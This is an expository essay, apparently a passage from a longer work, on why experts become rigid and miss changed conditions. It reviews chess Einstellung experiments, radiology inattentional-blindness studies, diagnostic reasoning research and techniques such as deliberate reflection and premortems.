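Researchers can use chess to repeat Luchins's experiment with experts. In 1990 Pertti Saariluoma gave 12 players several positions that they could win by "smothered mate", in which a player sacrifices the queen to block the enemy king's last escape. In the next position, smothered mate still worked but there were two shorter wins, and 10 of the 12 players missed both. In another experiment, six players chose the best solution only 11 percent of the time when a more familiar one was available. Six similar players found it 69 percent of the time when Saariluoma moved one piece so that the familiar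 solution no longer worked.

Saariluoma's players were mostly not very strong, so Bilalić and colleagues tested a wider range. Their candidate masters were rated about three standard deviations above the average player and their grandmasters more than five, on a scale with a mean of 1500 and a standard deviation of 200. Each expert saw a position with a smothered mate in five moves and a less familiar mate in three, and had unlimited time to find the shortest win. Those who missed the shorter mate then saw the same position with one bishop moved, which ruled out the smothered mate. Weaker players saw only this second version.

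The researchers also showed both solutions to 12 other experts and asked them how many players of each rank would find the short mate in the first version. The table lists their predictions next to the results.

| Rank | Players | Found the short mate, familiar mate available | Prediction | Found the short mate, familiar mate removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | 6 | 100% | – | Not tested |
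| International master | 6 | 50% | 86% | 100% |
| Master | 11 | 18% | 74% | 100% |
| Candidate master | 11 | 0% | 59% | 100% |
| Class A | 8 | Not tested | – | 63% |
| Class B | 8 | Not tested | – | 13% |
| Class C (average) | 8 | Not tested | – | 0% |

The candidate masters all knew enough to find the short mate, but none found it while the smothered mate was also possible. One of the 12 experts had told the researchers they would need a harder problem because no master would miss the answer. If experts misjudge the effect this badly in their own game, we can't rely on them to warn each other about it.

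Bilalić and colleagues say that the familiar mate reduced experts to the level of players three standard deviations weaker. Masters with the distraction, for example, did about as well as class B players without it. This comparison is rough, since only two of 11 masters and one of eight class B players succeeded. The grandmasters' perfect score also rests on only six people. Even if grandmasters found the short mate just 60 percent of the time, all six would succeed about one time in 20, and in the researchers' own statistical model, an average grandmaster has a 64 percent chance of finding it. Still, the rise in success from candidate master to grandmaster is too steep to be an accident.

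The table also shows why the size of a loss is a poor measure of rigidity. When the familiar mate was available, none of the candidate masters found the short mate. The average players failed to find the short mate even without the familiar one, so their results could not get worse, and the absence of a loss does not show that they were more flexible.

Missing the short mate would not matter in a real game, because both mates win. A second experiment therefore used positions where the familiar move was clearly worse, and 36 other experts tried to find the best move. In the four harder positions, international masters and grandmasters together found it 92 percent of the time, masters 69 percent and candidate masters 35 percent. In one of these positions, the familiar move loses by force. In a fifth, easier position, every expert found the best move, so even the candidate masters were not rigid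 in general.

The top players were better both at thinking of the right move and at abandoning the wrong one. In half of cases, they saw the better move immediately. In the three positions where some players saw the best move at once, the top players who missed it at first went on to find it in 11 of 12 cases, compared with 13 of 24 for masters and 11 of 32 for candidate masters.

### Where the players looked

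Every player in the smothered-mate experiment, including the grandmasters, noticed the familiar mate first and then looked for a shorter one. To find out why most of them failed, the same researchers recorded the eye movements of new groups of candidate masters. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) describes the results.

The players said they were searching for a shorter win, but they kept looking back at the squares that mattered for the smothered mate and spent little time on the squares they needed for the shorter win.

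The researchers suggest that a familiar idea guides a player's attention. Once he recognises the smothered mate, he looks at the pieces involved in it, and what he sees there confirms that it works. He believes he is searching with an open mind, but he is mostly looking at the same part of the board. The effect continued even after the smothered mate was removed from the position. Players who had first seen the version with the smothered mate then took 78 seconds on average to find the short mate, compared with 37 seconds for a comparable group who had never seen that version.

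The players' eye movements might be a result of being stuck as well as a cause, since a player who has thought of no other solution has little reason to look elsewhere. In the original experiment, the players who failed searched for only eight or nine seconds after seeing the smothered mate, although they had unlimited time. Bilalić and colleagues rightly point out that the successful players searched no longer, so the failures were not simply lazier. But a candidate master who needs 37 seconds to find the short mate without any distraction will probably not find it in eight. A satisfactory answer seems to do harm partly by ending the search too soon.

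Sheridan and Reingold (2013) tested the explanation independently in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, with 17 experts and 17 novices (unrated but active club players). The experts took 0.4 seconds on average to look at the corner with the familiar move, and the novices took 0.7. In one position, the familiar move was good but not the best, and 8 of the 17 players in each group chose it. Those players kept looking at that corner, while the nine experts who chose a better move gradually looked away.

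In the other three positions, the familiar move was a blunder. None of the experts played it, and most of the novices avoided it too. So experts can drop a familiar idea when they see that it fails. It is harder to drop one that still works tolerably well, or one whose fault is difficult to see. The fault was probably difficult to see in the earlier experiment where the familiar move lost by force.

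### Whether a changed game is a new game

Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the way to avoid inflexibility is "not less expertise but more". They do not think the bridge study counts against this. They argue that changing the rules of bridge creates a new game, in which bridge experts are not experts. In their view, the experts' difficulties show only that people struggle when they move to a different field, however similar it looks.

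This seems right as a point about what expertise is, since nobody can be an expert at a game invented that morning. But an expert whose field changes is in the same position. An accountant who knew the old deductions is not yet an expert in the new ones, though he did not choose to change fields. He still has the same title and the same clients, who will still come to him for advice. If we stop calling him an expert whenever the rules change, experts become flexible by definition, but his clients are no better off.

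The objection also limits what we can conclude from the chess results. According to the researchers, grandmasters avoided fixating on the smothered mate because they knew the short mate well enough to think of it within seconds. More expertise helped because the better answer was already part of chess and could be learned through further practice. After a real change, nobody has practised the new answer. Twenty more years of working under the old tax law would not have taught the accountants that a deduction had been removed, and might have made the deduction harder to forget.

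The third experiment in the 2008 paper comes closest to testing a cue that has lost its meaning. Its 12 players all specialised in the same line of play. A standard plan was correct in the first position but no longer worked in the second, where a bishop stood on a different square. All 12 players solved both positions. In the third, the bishop stayed on its new square, but a knight had also moved, which made the plan correct again.

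Four of the five grandmasters found it, and none of the seven masters and candidate masters did. Most of the players thought of the plan but rejected it, apparently because the bishop was still on the wrong square. The strongest players were not satisfied with the alternatives either, so they went back to the plan and worked out that the knight had made the difference. Their flexibility came from knowing more. But they could check the plan by calculation because the rules of chess had stayed the same, whereas a nurse new to a neonatal ward cannot calculate which signs of infection are reversed in newborns.

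A little evidence from outside chess suggests that the very best experts are less easily trapped. Bilalić and colleagues cite a study by Lewandowsky and Kirsner (2000) in which expert bushfire fighters made opposite predictions about how a fire would spread, depending on the context of the problem. One senior expert got it right, but one person is weak evidence.

Chess may also make experts look more flexible than they are in other occupations. Its rules never change, but after the opening a player constantly meets new positions, and he normally checks his first idea before playing it. Bilalić and colleagues accept that chess may therefore be a poor place to look for inflexibility, but they reply that skilled typists can stop within a couple of keystrokes of noticing an error, and that table tennis players can adjust the bat in the last 150 milliseconds of the ball's flight. This takes impressive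 control, but the typist and the player already know the right response and don't have to give up a rule that used to be correct.

If Dane is right that entrenchment depends partly on the task environment, a job that keeps presenting new problems should make people less rigid than one that repeats the same few. An accountant who has prepared the same return for the same sort of client for twenty years would then be among the most likely to become rigid. A fair test would compare equally skilled people from both kinds of job after the same change, and follow them long enough to see who learns the new rules first.

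## Whether experts notice changed conditions

The accountants who misapplied the new tax rule had at least read about it. At work, a change may come without any announcement, and an expert has to notice it before she can adapt. When Klein considers this problem, he thinks of experts who recognise an anomaly, an observation that conflicts with what their reading of the situation predicts. He counts this ability as a mark of real expertise. Kahneman thinks instead of people who feel sure when they shouldn't, and he stresses that people can't tell a skilled intuition from a faulty one by how it feels.

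Klein's view fits some doctors, who sense that a patient's symptoms match no familiar illness and deliberately search for the diagnosis. A puzzle from the psychologist Shane Frederick illustrates Kahneman's view. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. People immediately think that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Adding up the prices shows the mistake, because a 10-cent ball would make the total $1.20. Yet about half of the students at universities such as Harvard and MIT got it wrong, as did about 90 percent at somewhat less selective ones. Many people don't check the wrong answer because it feels like any other answer.

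### What an expert can sense

Klein and Kahneman can both be right because they describe different abilities. An expert notices an anomaly by comparing what she observes with what she expects, as the fire captain did when the room was too hot and too quiet. To judge whether an intuition is sound, she would have to trace where it came from, which people do badly.

An expert's unease can therefore be a useful warning, but how reassuring her calm is depends on the kind of change. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 house fires a commander attends are dangerous in some unusual way. If the danger usually shows, he might feel uneasy at 40 of those 50 and at 40 of the 950 ordinary fires. Half of his worries would then be justified. His calm would also be informative, because only 10 of the 920 fires that didn't worry him, or about 1 percent, would be dangerous.

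Now suppose the unusual danger is damaged heat shielding, which leaves the smoke and flames looking the same. He will feel uneasy at about 4 percent of fires whether or not the shielding is sound, so he will worry at only 2 of the 50 dangerous ones. Of the 958 fires where he feels calm, 48 are dangerous, or 5 percent, the same share as among all 1,000 fires. His calm is therefore no evidence that a fire is safe, even though it feels the same to him in both examples.

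Kahneman and Klein repeat a saying that true experts know when they don't know. They add that nonexperts do not, whether or not they think they are experts. An expert whose field has changed has become a nonexpert in the part that changed, and she may have lost the ability to recognize what she doesn't know. But she still has her old expectations, so she can be surprised when something doesn't fit them. A beginner lacks those expectations. For example, a nurse who has never learned how a healthy baby looks can't be surprised by one who looks different.

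An expert can miss a change because it breaks none of her expectations, because she notices something odd and explains it away, or because only later outcomes could reveal it. Some of these failures are much better documented than others, and much of the evidence comes from people who faced an unusual case rather than a change in their whole field.

### How people come to suspect a problem

In *Problem detection*, Klein, Pliske and colleagues (2004) studied how people first become concerned that events are taking an unexpected and undesirable turn. They drew on a collection of more than 1,000 incidents from earlier interviews with nurses, weather forecasters, naval officers, firefighters and others. They also interviewed five wildland firefighters and three surgeons. For a conference paper on the same work, Klein, Pliske and colleagues (1999) had selected 52 incidents that involved problem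 detection.

An experienced nurse was supervising a trainee who had almost finished her orientation. As the nurse walked past a baby in an incubator, its colour caught her eye. The skin was mottled and the belly slightly rounded. She checked the chart, which showed an unstable temperature, and noticed that the baby's heel was still bleeding several minutes after a blood test. The trainee said that the baby seemed sleepy. The nurse immediately fetched a doctor, who started antibiotics. The baby was developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

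The trainee had noticed that the baby's temperature had dropped at each of four readings, and each time she had turned up the heat in the incubator. She thought the baby was cold, while the experienced nurse took the drops as a sign of illness.

Klein and colleagues use this case to argue against Cowan's 1986 theory that people notice a problem once small discrepancies between what they see and what they want add up past a threshold. The trainee saw a falling temperature four times without treating it as a sign of anything serious. They think a person must already be able to imagine another interpretation before an observation looks like a discrepancy. They suggest that in subtle cases, noticing the sign and rethinking the situation may be a single mental act.

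If this is right, whether an expert can notice a change depends on whether she can imagine what has changed. The nurse had seen babies with sepsis before, so she had a second interpretation available. When a change is happening for the first time, nobody has seen examples of it. An expert may then notice only that something is wrong, as the fire captain did, and this seems to require a strong and specific expectation.

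The nurse's story doesn't clearly rule out Cowan's theory. She gathered four or five signs before she called the doctor, which looks much like adding up discrepancies. Klein and colleagues reply that she was worried from her first glance, but she described that glance after she knew the diagnosis. They offer their conclusions as hypotheses, and they didn't code the incidents or count how often anything happened. Their collection can show how experts detect problems, but not how often they miss them.

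Experts sometimes notice that an expected event has not happened. During the 1991 Gulf War, the commander of an American cruiser received a report that Iraqi forces had fired an Exocet missile in his general direction. He prepared his crew to defend the ship, then realised that none of the other ships nearby had reported a missile, though they should have detected one too. He concluded that the report was probably wrong, kept his defences up and turned most of his attention elsewhere. There was no missile. A novice might not have known to expect messages from the other ships.

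Experts also differ in how actively they look for problems. According to Klein and colleagues, skilled weather forecasters arrive at work looking for the "problem of the day", the unsettled part of the weather that will need close watching. Less skilled forecasters often just try to make the best estimate. In half of the incidents from the neonatal ward, the nurses were already vigilant. This is consistent with the idea that people find more problems when they are looking for them, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often nurses are vigilant on uneventful shifts.

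### Visible things that experts miss

*The invisible gorilla strikes again* (Drew, Vo and Wolfe, 2013) reports the best-known experiment on what experts overlook. The researchers asked 24 radiologists to search sets of scans for lung nodules, which are small abnormal growths. They had put a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last set. Twenty of the radiologists missed it, although eye-tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it.

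Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something fully visible but unexpected while attending to something else. All 25 participants without medical training missed the gorilla, and they were also worse than the radiologists at finding the nodules. The four people who noticed the gorilla were all radiologists. If those four had been picked at random from the 49 participants, that would have happened about one time in 20. Nothing in these results suggests that expertise caused the failure, although expertise didn't prevent it either.

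Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, reviewed 14 papers on such failures and also described research outside medicine. The table gives some of the comparisons they report between more and less experienced people.

| Unexpected object | Less experienced people who noticed it | More experienced people who noticed it |
|---|---|---|
| Gorilla in a lung scan | 0 of 25 people without medical training | 4 of 24 radiologists |
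| Gun on a dashboard in a simulated traffic stop | 42% of police trainees | 67% of experienced officers |
| The clearest gorilla in a series of X-rays | 1 of 25 second-year chiropractic students | 9 of 26 fourth-year students |
| Gorilla's head in a chest X-ray | 11 of 152 trainee anaesthetists | 23 of 547 qualified anaesthetists |

The more experienced group noticed more often in the first three rows. In the last row, the less experienced group noticed slightly more often, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison of chiropractic students is weaker than it looks, because they saw three gorillas of different clarity, and anyone who spotted one could have started looking for others.

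The police study seems the most relevant to ordinary expertise, because a gun matters more to a police officer than a gorilla does to a radiologist. Officers experienced in traffic stops have presumably learned to check for weapons, so the gun was probably less unexpected to them. Hults and colleagues suggest that expertise may help by making people expect more things, without improving their ability to notice something truly unexpected. If so, an expert might quickly see the kinds of change that her field has prepared her for but be no better than anyone else at seeing new ones.

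Radiologists also miss things that matter to patients. In another study in the review, 50 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, and the last scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three failed to report the mass and 15 failed to report the lymph nodes. Neither years of experience nor the number of chest scans they read each week predicted who would notice. The study had no novices, so it can't show whether they would have done better or worse.

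Whether experts notice changed conditions seems to depend largely on what they expect. Hults and colleagues describe a study in which brain specialists, during a routine reading of MRI scans, missed lesions in 21 of 60 patients known to have them. Two radiologists who were told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in 55 or 56 of the 60 patients, on average.

The rarity of a problem can also affect how people look for it. *Visual Illusions in Radiology* reports that radiologists may miss more abnormalities when abnormalities are rare, and that they look at images longer when they expect to find disease, as in X-rays of known smokers. Important changes in a profession's rules are usually much rarer than disease in an X-ray. If the same effect applies, an expert whose field has been stable for twenty years will spend little time checking whether it has changed.

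Narrow attention also has benefits, and an article in National Geographic argues that radiologists are useful precisely because their attention is focused and selectively blind. This is a fair reply to the charge that missing the gorilla shows incompetence, since radiologists are not supposed to be looking for gorillas, but it is less convincing for the breast mass. Whether the benefits of narrow attention outweigh the harm depends on how often something important lies outside it, and that can change without the expert noticing.

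Equipment that helps with the main task can narrow attention further. In an experiment that Hults and colleagues review, surgeons and trainees steered a camera through a model of a head. Those who saw the outlines of important structures drawn over the picture steered more accurately, but only 1 of 15 noticed either a loose screw or an optic nerve in the wrong place, compared with 12 of 17 who used an ordinary display. In another study, pilots with a head-mounted display followed the planned flight path more closely but were more likely to miss critical, unexpected events. Both studies compared displays, so neither shows that experience made people miss things, and the surgical study had too few participants to compare surgeons with trainees.

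None of these experiments quite tests whether an expert notices a changed environment. The gorilla did not change what a lung nodule looks like or what it means for the patient, so a radiologist who missed it could still judge every nodule correctly. But a commander who doesn't learn that shielding is damaged will misread the smoke and flames he does see. The experiments show that even highly trained people can miss something in front of them. An expert who does notice a relevant change must still work out how it affects everything else.

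### Changes that do not look like changes

Klein and colleagues describe a pattern called "going sour", in which a situation slowly gets worse but no single symptom signals a problem. In one of their cases, a nurse who cared for a very premature baby every night saw fine tremors on one side of his body. She suspected seizures, but the doctors disagreed. The next night the tremors seemed stronger and more frequent, and his blood oxygen fell each time. By the third night she had persuaded a doctor to order tests, which found a severe bleed. Each episode was easy to dismiss, but she could compare it with what she had seen the night before.

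Experts can also fail to notice a change because they depend on instruments. Surgeons who remove gallbladders through small incisions (keyhole surgery) told the researchers that they missed the "feel" of open surgery. A surgeon who has learned to recognise tissue partly by touch loses that cue, and the picture on the screen may look normal when touch would have warned him.

In a simulator study by Olson and Sarter, airline pilots had to accept or reject actions recommended by automated systems. Some recommendations conflicted with safe operation, but the pilots often didn't notice because they couldn't anticipate how accepting a recommendation would affect the aircraft's later configuration. Nothing looked wrong when they had to decide. The study had no novice pilots for comparison, so it doesn't show whether experience helped or hurt.

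In some workplaces, an expert sees so many harmless oddities that an important one doesn't stand out. Mumaw and colleagues found that a nuclear power plant's state kept changing as minor equipment failures accumulated. Many of these failures did not affect safety, and crews could repair them only when the unit was shut down. Operators had to know which strange readings came from known faults. A skilled operator who decides that a strange reading is harmless is usually right.

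### Explaining an anomaly away

In *LCS*, Feltovich, Johnson and colleagues ran a strong test of how people treat contrary evidence when diagnosing heart disease in children. The title stands for "logical competitor sets", groups of diseases that doctors easily confuse. Four medical students, four trainees and four experts read real patients' records one finding at a time while thinking aloud. Some records pointed strongly to the wrong disease at first and later included evidence against it.

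One patient had a narrowing just below the aortic valve, through which blood leaves the heart. Narrowing of the valve itself is more common and causes a similar vibration and murmur, but it normally also causes a click. The next finding in the record was that there was no click, which was very strong evidence against the more common disease.

Eight of the 12 participants diagnosed the common disease anyway. Two students misunderstood the disease and thought the missing click supported the diagnosis. Two other participants didn't connect the click with the disease. The remaining four (a student, a trainee and two of the experts) recognised that the missing click counted against their diagnosis but kept it.

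The student and the trainee show how this can happen. The trainee found the missing click "funny", but both regained their confidence when an X-ray showed an enlarged aorta, which fits a narrowed valve. The student suggested that whoever examined the patient might have been wrong about the click. According to Feltovich and colleagues, both apparently believed that a narrowed valve enlarges the aorta, which then causes the click. On that view, the X-ray was better evidence than the click, so once they had the X-ray they could safely ignore the missing click.

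In fact, a narrowed valve causes the click and the enlarged aorta separately, so the X-ray could not make up for the missing click. The students' introductory textbook stated or strongly implied the wrong order of causes. The student and the trainee were reasoning sensibly from a false belief they had learned, but to an observer their reasoning would look just like a stubborn refusal to accept evidence.

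No student made the correct diagnosis, but two trainees and two experts did. The successful experts were faculty members with more than 20 years of practice and perhaps 5,000 to 10,000 patients each, while the unsuccessful experts had seen about 400. One of the successful experts thought of all three forms of the disease as soon as he read about the vibration. The other said confidently that the patient must have the common form "until proved otherwise", but he knew what would prove him wrong and dropped that diagnosis at the next finding.

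This result counts against the idea that long experience makes people cling to a diagnosis, though the sample is tiny. If chance had decided which four of the 12 were correct, both faculty members would have been among them about one time in 11. As with the chess problems that grandmasters solved, the right answer was already known in the field. A disease that medicine had not yet described would have been a harder and more relevant test.

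Feltovich and others later identified what they call "knowledge shields", the arguments people use to protect a belief from contrary evidence. LITFL's *Cognitive Rigidity* puts the number at more than 20. Blaming the examiner for the missing click looks like a typical one.

### Whether experts explain away more than novices

Klein and colleagues suggest that experts may be more likely to hold on to a mistaken explanation, because they are better able to explain away inconvenient data. The evidence for this is weak, but the idea is plausible. A beginner who sees a strange reading may have no idea what caused it, while a veteran can think of a faulty sensor, a recent repair and a similar reading last winter that turned out to be harmless.

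Klein and colleagues cite research by De Keyser and Woods on operators in real and simulated emergencies at nuclear power plants, steel mills and similar sites. The operators tended to keep an interpretation that had been correct, or at least reasonable, when they formed it, and they discounted later evidence that the situation had changed. People who arrived later often diagnosed the problem correctly. This is close to the question of changed conditions, since some of the operators had started out right. But the newcomers were not necessarily less expert, and they had not committed to the old interpretation, so their success suggests that the operators' errors came from commitment rather than expertise.

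*Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting* (Klein, 1995) gives some evidence in the other direction. Klein searched a database of decisions and found 25 labelled as poor. Lack of experience was by far the most common reason. A smaller number came from a lack of timely information, and in a third group, the decision maker had all the information but explained each clue away. Klein doesn't give a number for each reason or say how many decisions the inexperienced people made. Still, if experts were especially prone to explaining clues away, we might expect that reason to be more common in a database about experienced people.

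Explaining away evidence can have terrible results. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for an attacking fighter, killing everyone on board. Collins, in *Gary Klein on confirmation bias in heuristics and biases research*, quotes the Navy's official report, which concluded that a crew member seemed to have distorted the data "in an unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario" after an early signal suggested a military aircraft. The investigators inferred this unconscious attempt afterwards, and their report also mentions stress. One disaster can't show whether a less experienced crew would have avoided the mistake.

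But experts can also be right to reject contrary evidence. A nurse in the problem-detection study was caring for a large newborn who was pale, sweating and shaking, and she suspected low blood sugar. A quick test gave a reading between 45 and 90, and only a reading below 45 would have been critical. She repeated the test several times and kept getting results she didn't believe. She wondered whether the test strips were faulty or she had washed the blood off with hot water instead of cold. Finally she asked someone from the laboratory to run a proper test, and the result was 25.

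Like the student who doubted the missing click, this nurse blamed the measurement when it conflicted with her diagnosis. She turned out to be right, and she also obtained an independent test, which the student could not do with a typed record. LITFL argues that people who dropped their understanding of a situation at the first anomaly would usually end up understanding it less well. So explaining away an anomaly doesn't by itself show that an expert is rigid.

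The danger is greater when an expert explains away several anomalies one at a time. Suppose a nurse thinks a baby has a 5 percent chance of being ill, then sees five separate signs, each twice as likely in an ill baby as in a healthy one. The first sign should raise her estimate only to about 10 percent, so it is reasonable to think the baby is probably fine. But each sign doubles the odds of illness, so after five signs the odds have risen from 1:19 to 32:19, a 63 percent chance. If she explains away each sign and then forgets it, her estimate will still be 5 percent.

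Klein and colleagues suspect that each anomaly a person explains away makes the next one easier to dismiss, so confidence in the old interpretation may grow until it suddenly collapses. If so, conclusive evidence would have less effect on someone who had already dismissed several minor signs than on someone who had seen none. They proposed this as a subject for future research. The effect would matter a great deal when conditions change gradually, because minor signs then appear long before a conclusive one.

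### When only outcomes reveal the change

When the cues look the same after a change, an expert can learn about the change only from results. The cues looked the same to the estate agent whose buyers stopped caring about the city centre.

Even with good feedback, an expert can take a long time to notice a change. An expert who is normally right in 80 percent of cases would expect to have got 16 of her last 20 right. If she got only 12, something may have changed, or she may have been unlucky. The table shows how often she would suspect a change under a strict rule and a looser one.

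| She suspects a change if she got | Accuracy still 80% | Accuracy now 75% | Accuracy now 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 or fewer right out of 20 | 3% | 10% | 58% |
| 14 or fewer right out of 20 | 20% | 38% | 87% |

With the strict rule, she rarely has a false alarm, but she misses a fall in accuracy to 60 percent about four times in ten, even though her errors have doubled. With the looser rule, she catches most large changes but has a false alarm in one of every five sets of 20 cases. Neither rule works well for detecting a fall to 75 percent.

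Her best rule depends on how often her field changes. Suppose a large change lowers her accuracy to 60 percent in only one of every 50 sets of 20 cases. About 8 percent of her alarms would be real under the looser rule, and about 27 percent under the strict rule. In a very stable field, then, an expert who treats a run of bad results as bad luck will usually be right. But the same habit will make her slow to notice when the field does change, even if she is not stubborn or careless.

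Delays make this worse. A selector who hires ten people a year, and learns a year later how each has done, must wait about three years after a change to see 20 results from the new conditions. In the first of those years, she hears about people she hired under the old conditions. Their success may reassure her even though her judgment has stopped working.

Some changes may never appear in an expert's results. Suppose a hiring manager takes only graduates because people without degrees used to do badly in the job. Then better training becomes available elsewhere, and people without degrees start doing just as well. The graduates she hires succeed as often as before, so her excellent record still seems to confirm a rule that no longer has any basis.

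A doctor may also miss a change if he keeps prescribing a drug after a better one has appeared. His patients recover as often as before, so he cannot tell from his own results that he could now give better care. A younger colleague who learned about the new drug in medical school may get better results without having noticed any change. To see the difference, the older doctor would need to compare his patients with hers, but his experience gives him no reason to do so.

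## What makes experts reconsider

The older doctor might reconsider his usual drug if a patient unexpectedly got worse, if his hospital made him review his prescriptions every January, or if the younger colleague showed him her results. Most methods for making experts reconsider likewise rely on an anomaly the expert notices, a scheduled pause, or information from outside the expert's own experience. Researchers have tested the first two kinds of method far more than the third. Neither of those two is sure to work on the doctor, because his patients keep recovering and he may have nothing new to think about in January.

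### When something looks wrong

*Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making* (Cohen, Freeman and Thompson, 1998) describes how experienced naval officers judge whether an approaching aircraft means to attack. In its model, as in Klein's, an officer first recognises the situation. He then applies a "quick test" to decide whether to think further. He should probably act at once unless there is time to wait, a mistake would be serious, and the situation is unfamiliar or doesn't quite fit the pattern he recognised.

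If he does think further, he criticises his own reading of the situation. He looks for gaps, where the evidence doesn't settle the question that matters, for conflicts, where it supports opposing conclusions, and for assumptions he hasn't examined. He can then collect more information, search his memory in a different way, or drop an assumption and see what follows. He stops when more thinking is no longer worth the delay.

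Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an incident in the Gulf of Sidra, off Libya. An aircraft appeared on radar close to an American ship and headed towards it at a speed that suggested a military plane. It didn't answer the radio, and after two miles it began to circle. The ship's tactical action officer suspected an attack. But further thought was justified, because there was still time, shooting down a friendly plane would have been a disaster, and attackers don't normally circle.

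The officer tried to tell the whole story of an attack, in which a Libyan pilot took off, stayed low and turned straight towards the ship, hoping to strike before the crew was ready. Neither the plane's circling nor its lack of a radar signal fit this story. The best explanation he could find was that the pilot's radar had broken. The captain then tried the story that the plane was American, its radio had failed, and the pilot was flying the triangle that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves. The track didn't look much like a triangle, so the captain had to assume that the pilot was flying it very badly.

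Under both explanations, a piece of equipment had broken, but a clumsy friendly pilot seemed more likely than an attacker who stopped to circle in plain view. The captain correctly judged that the plane was probably friendly, but he kept watching it and had weapons readied in case he was wrong.

The captain explained away an awkward fact, just as his officer had. Cohen and colleagues don't object to this, because in a confusing situation even the true story will usually conflict with some of the evidence. They compare explaining away to stretching a spring, which resists more each time and eventually snaps back. Klein suspects almost the opposite, that each anomaly a person explains away makes the next one easier to dismiss. The spring comparison probably suits people who remember how many excuses they have made. In an interview with McKinsey, Klein says people easily lose track and suggests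 showing them a list of what they have explained away. With the list, the nurse who dismissed five signs of illness one at a time would at least see all five together.

### Training officers to criticise their own judgments

Cohen and colleagues taught their method in two experiments. In the first, 40 officers had 90 minutes of training, while 20 others heard a lecture on problem solving and discussed their jobs. In the second, 35 officers attended sessions over two weeks, with no comparison group. The officers worked through simulated scenarios before and after, and the researchers stopped each scenario three times to ask what the crew of a particular aircraft or ship intended.

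| Measure | First experiment: trained / untrained officers | Second experiment: after / before training |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of conflicting evidence found per stop | 1.4 / 0.9 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| Possible intentions suggested per stop | 3.6 / 3.3 | 3.8 / 2.7 |
| Agreement with an expert, scenario where training had an effect | 77% / 43% | 81% / 60% |
| Agreement with an expert, other scenario | No change | No change |

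The difference between 3.6 and 3.3 could easily be due to chance. The officers clearly found more conflicting evidence, but their judgments improved in only two of the four scenarios. The expert standard came from one retired officer, who had also designed the scenarios. In the second experiment, some of the gain may have come from practice with the simulator.

The test questions also explicitly asked for conflicting evidence. This was sensible, because otherwise the trained officers might have done better just by guessing what the researchers wanted. But it means the results show what officers can find when asked, not whether they would look for it unprompted at sea.

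The quick test has a more serious limitation when the environment has changed, because an officer using it thinks further only if the situation seems unfamiliar or doesn't fit. To the commander outside the skyscraper with damaged heat shielding, the fire looks like others he has fought. By this test he should go ahead, even though he has a great deal to lose and perhaps a few minutes to think.

### Practising with surprises

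Training can also change how well people can interpret an anomaly. Researchers in the Netherlands had 20 airline pilots practise engine and rudder failures in a simulator of a small propeller plane that was largely unfamiliar to them. Half knew which failure was coming and repeated it several times. The others faced the failures in a mixed order, with changing winds and timings, and had to work out what had gone wrong.

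All the pilots later faced a new combination of problems, in which one engine lost more than half its power and the rudder then lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the other ten. The difference is very large for about half an hour of practice, although the groups were small and the test came soon afterwards.

The pilots also faced a surprise they had not practised for, an airspeed indicator that gradually began to read too low. The two groups took about the same time to identify this fault, allowing for chance. So varied practice seems to have taught the pilots how a plane behaves with uneven engine power, without making them better at handling surprises in general. Instructors can also vary only the conditions they think of, so a trainer who had never imagined damaged heat shielding would not have put it in an exercise.

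### Pausing without a reason to doubt

A scheduled pause doesn't require anyone to notice that something is wrong first. In medicine, the best-known version is "deliberate reflection", which Silvia Mamede and her colleagues developed. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* describes the procedure. A doctor reads a case and gives a first diagnosis, then lists the findings that support it, the findings that count against it, and the expected findings that are absent. She does the same for other possible diagnoses.

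Listing absent findings might have helped the participants in the heart-disease study who diagnosed a narrowed valve despite the missing click. But the two students who mistakenly thought the missing click supported their diagnosis would have listed it as evidence in favor.

The evidence on deliberate reflection is mixed. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* cites two reviews in which reflection was among the most effective and consistent ways to improve diagnosis. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* (Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues, 2019) reports gains in internal medicine and general practice. When that study began, nobody knew whether reflection would also help in fields such as dermatology, where doctors diagnose mostly by sight.

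By contrast, Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) found that guided reflection did not make medical students' diagnoses more accurate (*Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*). They gave fictional cases to 186 fourth- and fifth-year students, some of whom diagnosed by first impression while others used a short or long form of guided reflection. Perhaps the students didn't know enough to benefit. Reflection can't bring to mind a disease someone has never learned about, but it may help an experienced doctor who knows the right answer and hasn't thought of it. This would be encouraging for experts in a stable field, though after a change the experienced doctor may be in the same position as the students.

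Pausing is harder at a fire. Commanders often gather information and then act without an explicit plan, as Cohen-Hatton and Honey note in *Goal-Oriented Training Affects Decision-Making Processes*. They compared standard training with training that added "decision controls", brief questions about goals and risks. Wildfire Today reports that the study included 48 incident commanders from 11 British fire services, who had just had an hour of training.

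The training was meant to produce explicit plans that commanders could share with their crews. Sharing a plan is useful because crew members can object to it only if they have heard it. But a change in how commanders plan doesn't by itself show that they make better decisions.

### Imagining that the plan has failed

A premortem is a scheduled pause in which a team describes its plan and then imagines that the plan has been a disaster. Each person takes two minutes to write down why it failed. The facilitator then goes round the table collecting reasons, starting with the leader.

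Kahneman and Klein give two arguments for the premortem. People can apparently think of more criticisms when told that an outcome is certain, an effect psychologists call prospective hindsight. And as an organisation commits to a plan, its members gradually stop voicing their doubts. Klein explains in the McKinsey interview that a premortem gives them a reason to speak up, because they can look clever by finding a problem nobody else has thought of.

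Both arguments are plausible, but they concern how many objections people raise. A team could raise twenty objections and still miss the one that matters, or abandon a good plan because of a bad objection. Kahneman and Klein cite no trial showing that premortems improve teams' decisions. They present the method as promising, and because it takes little effort, it is reasonable to try it without waiting for proof.

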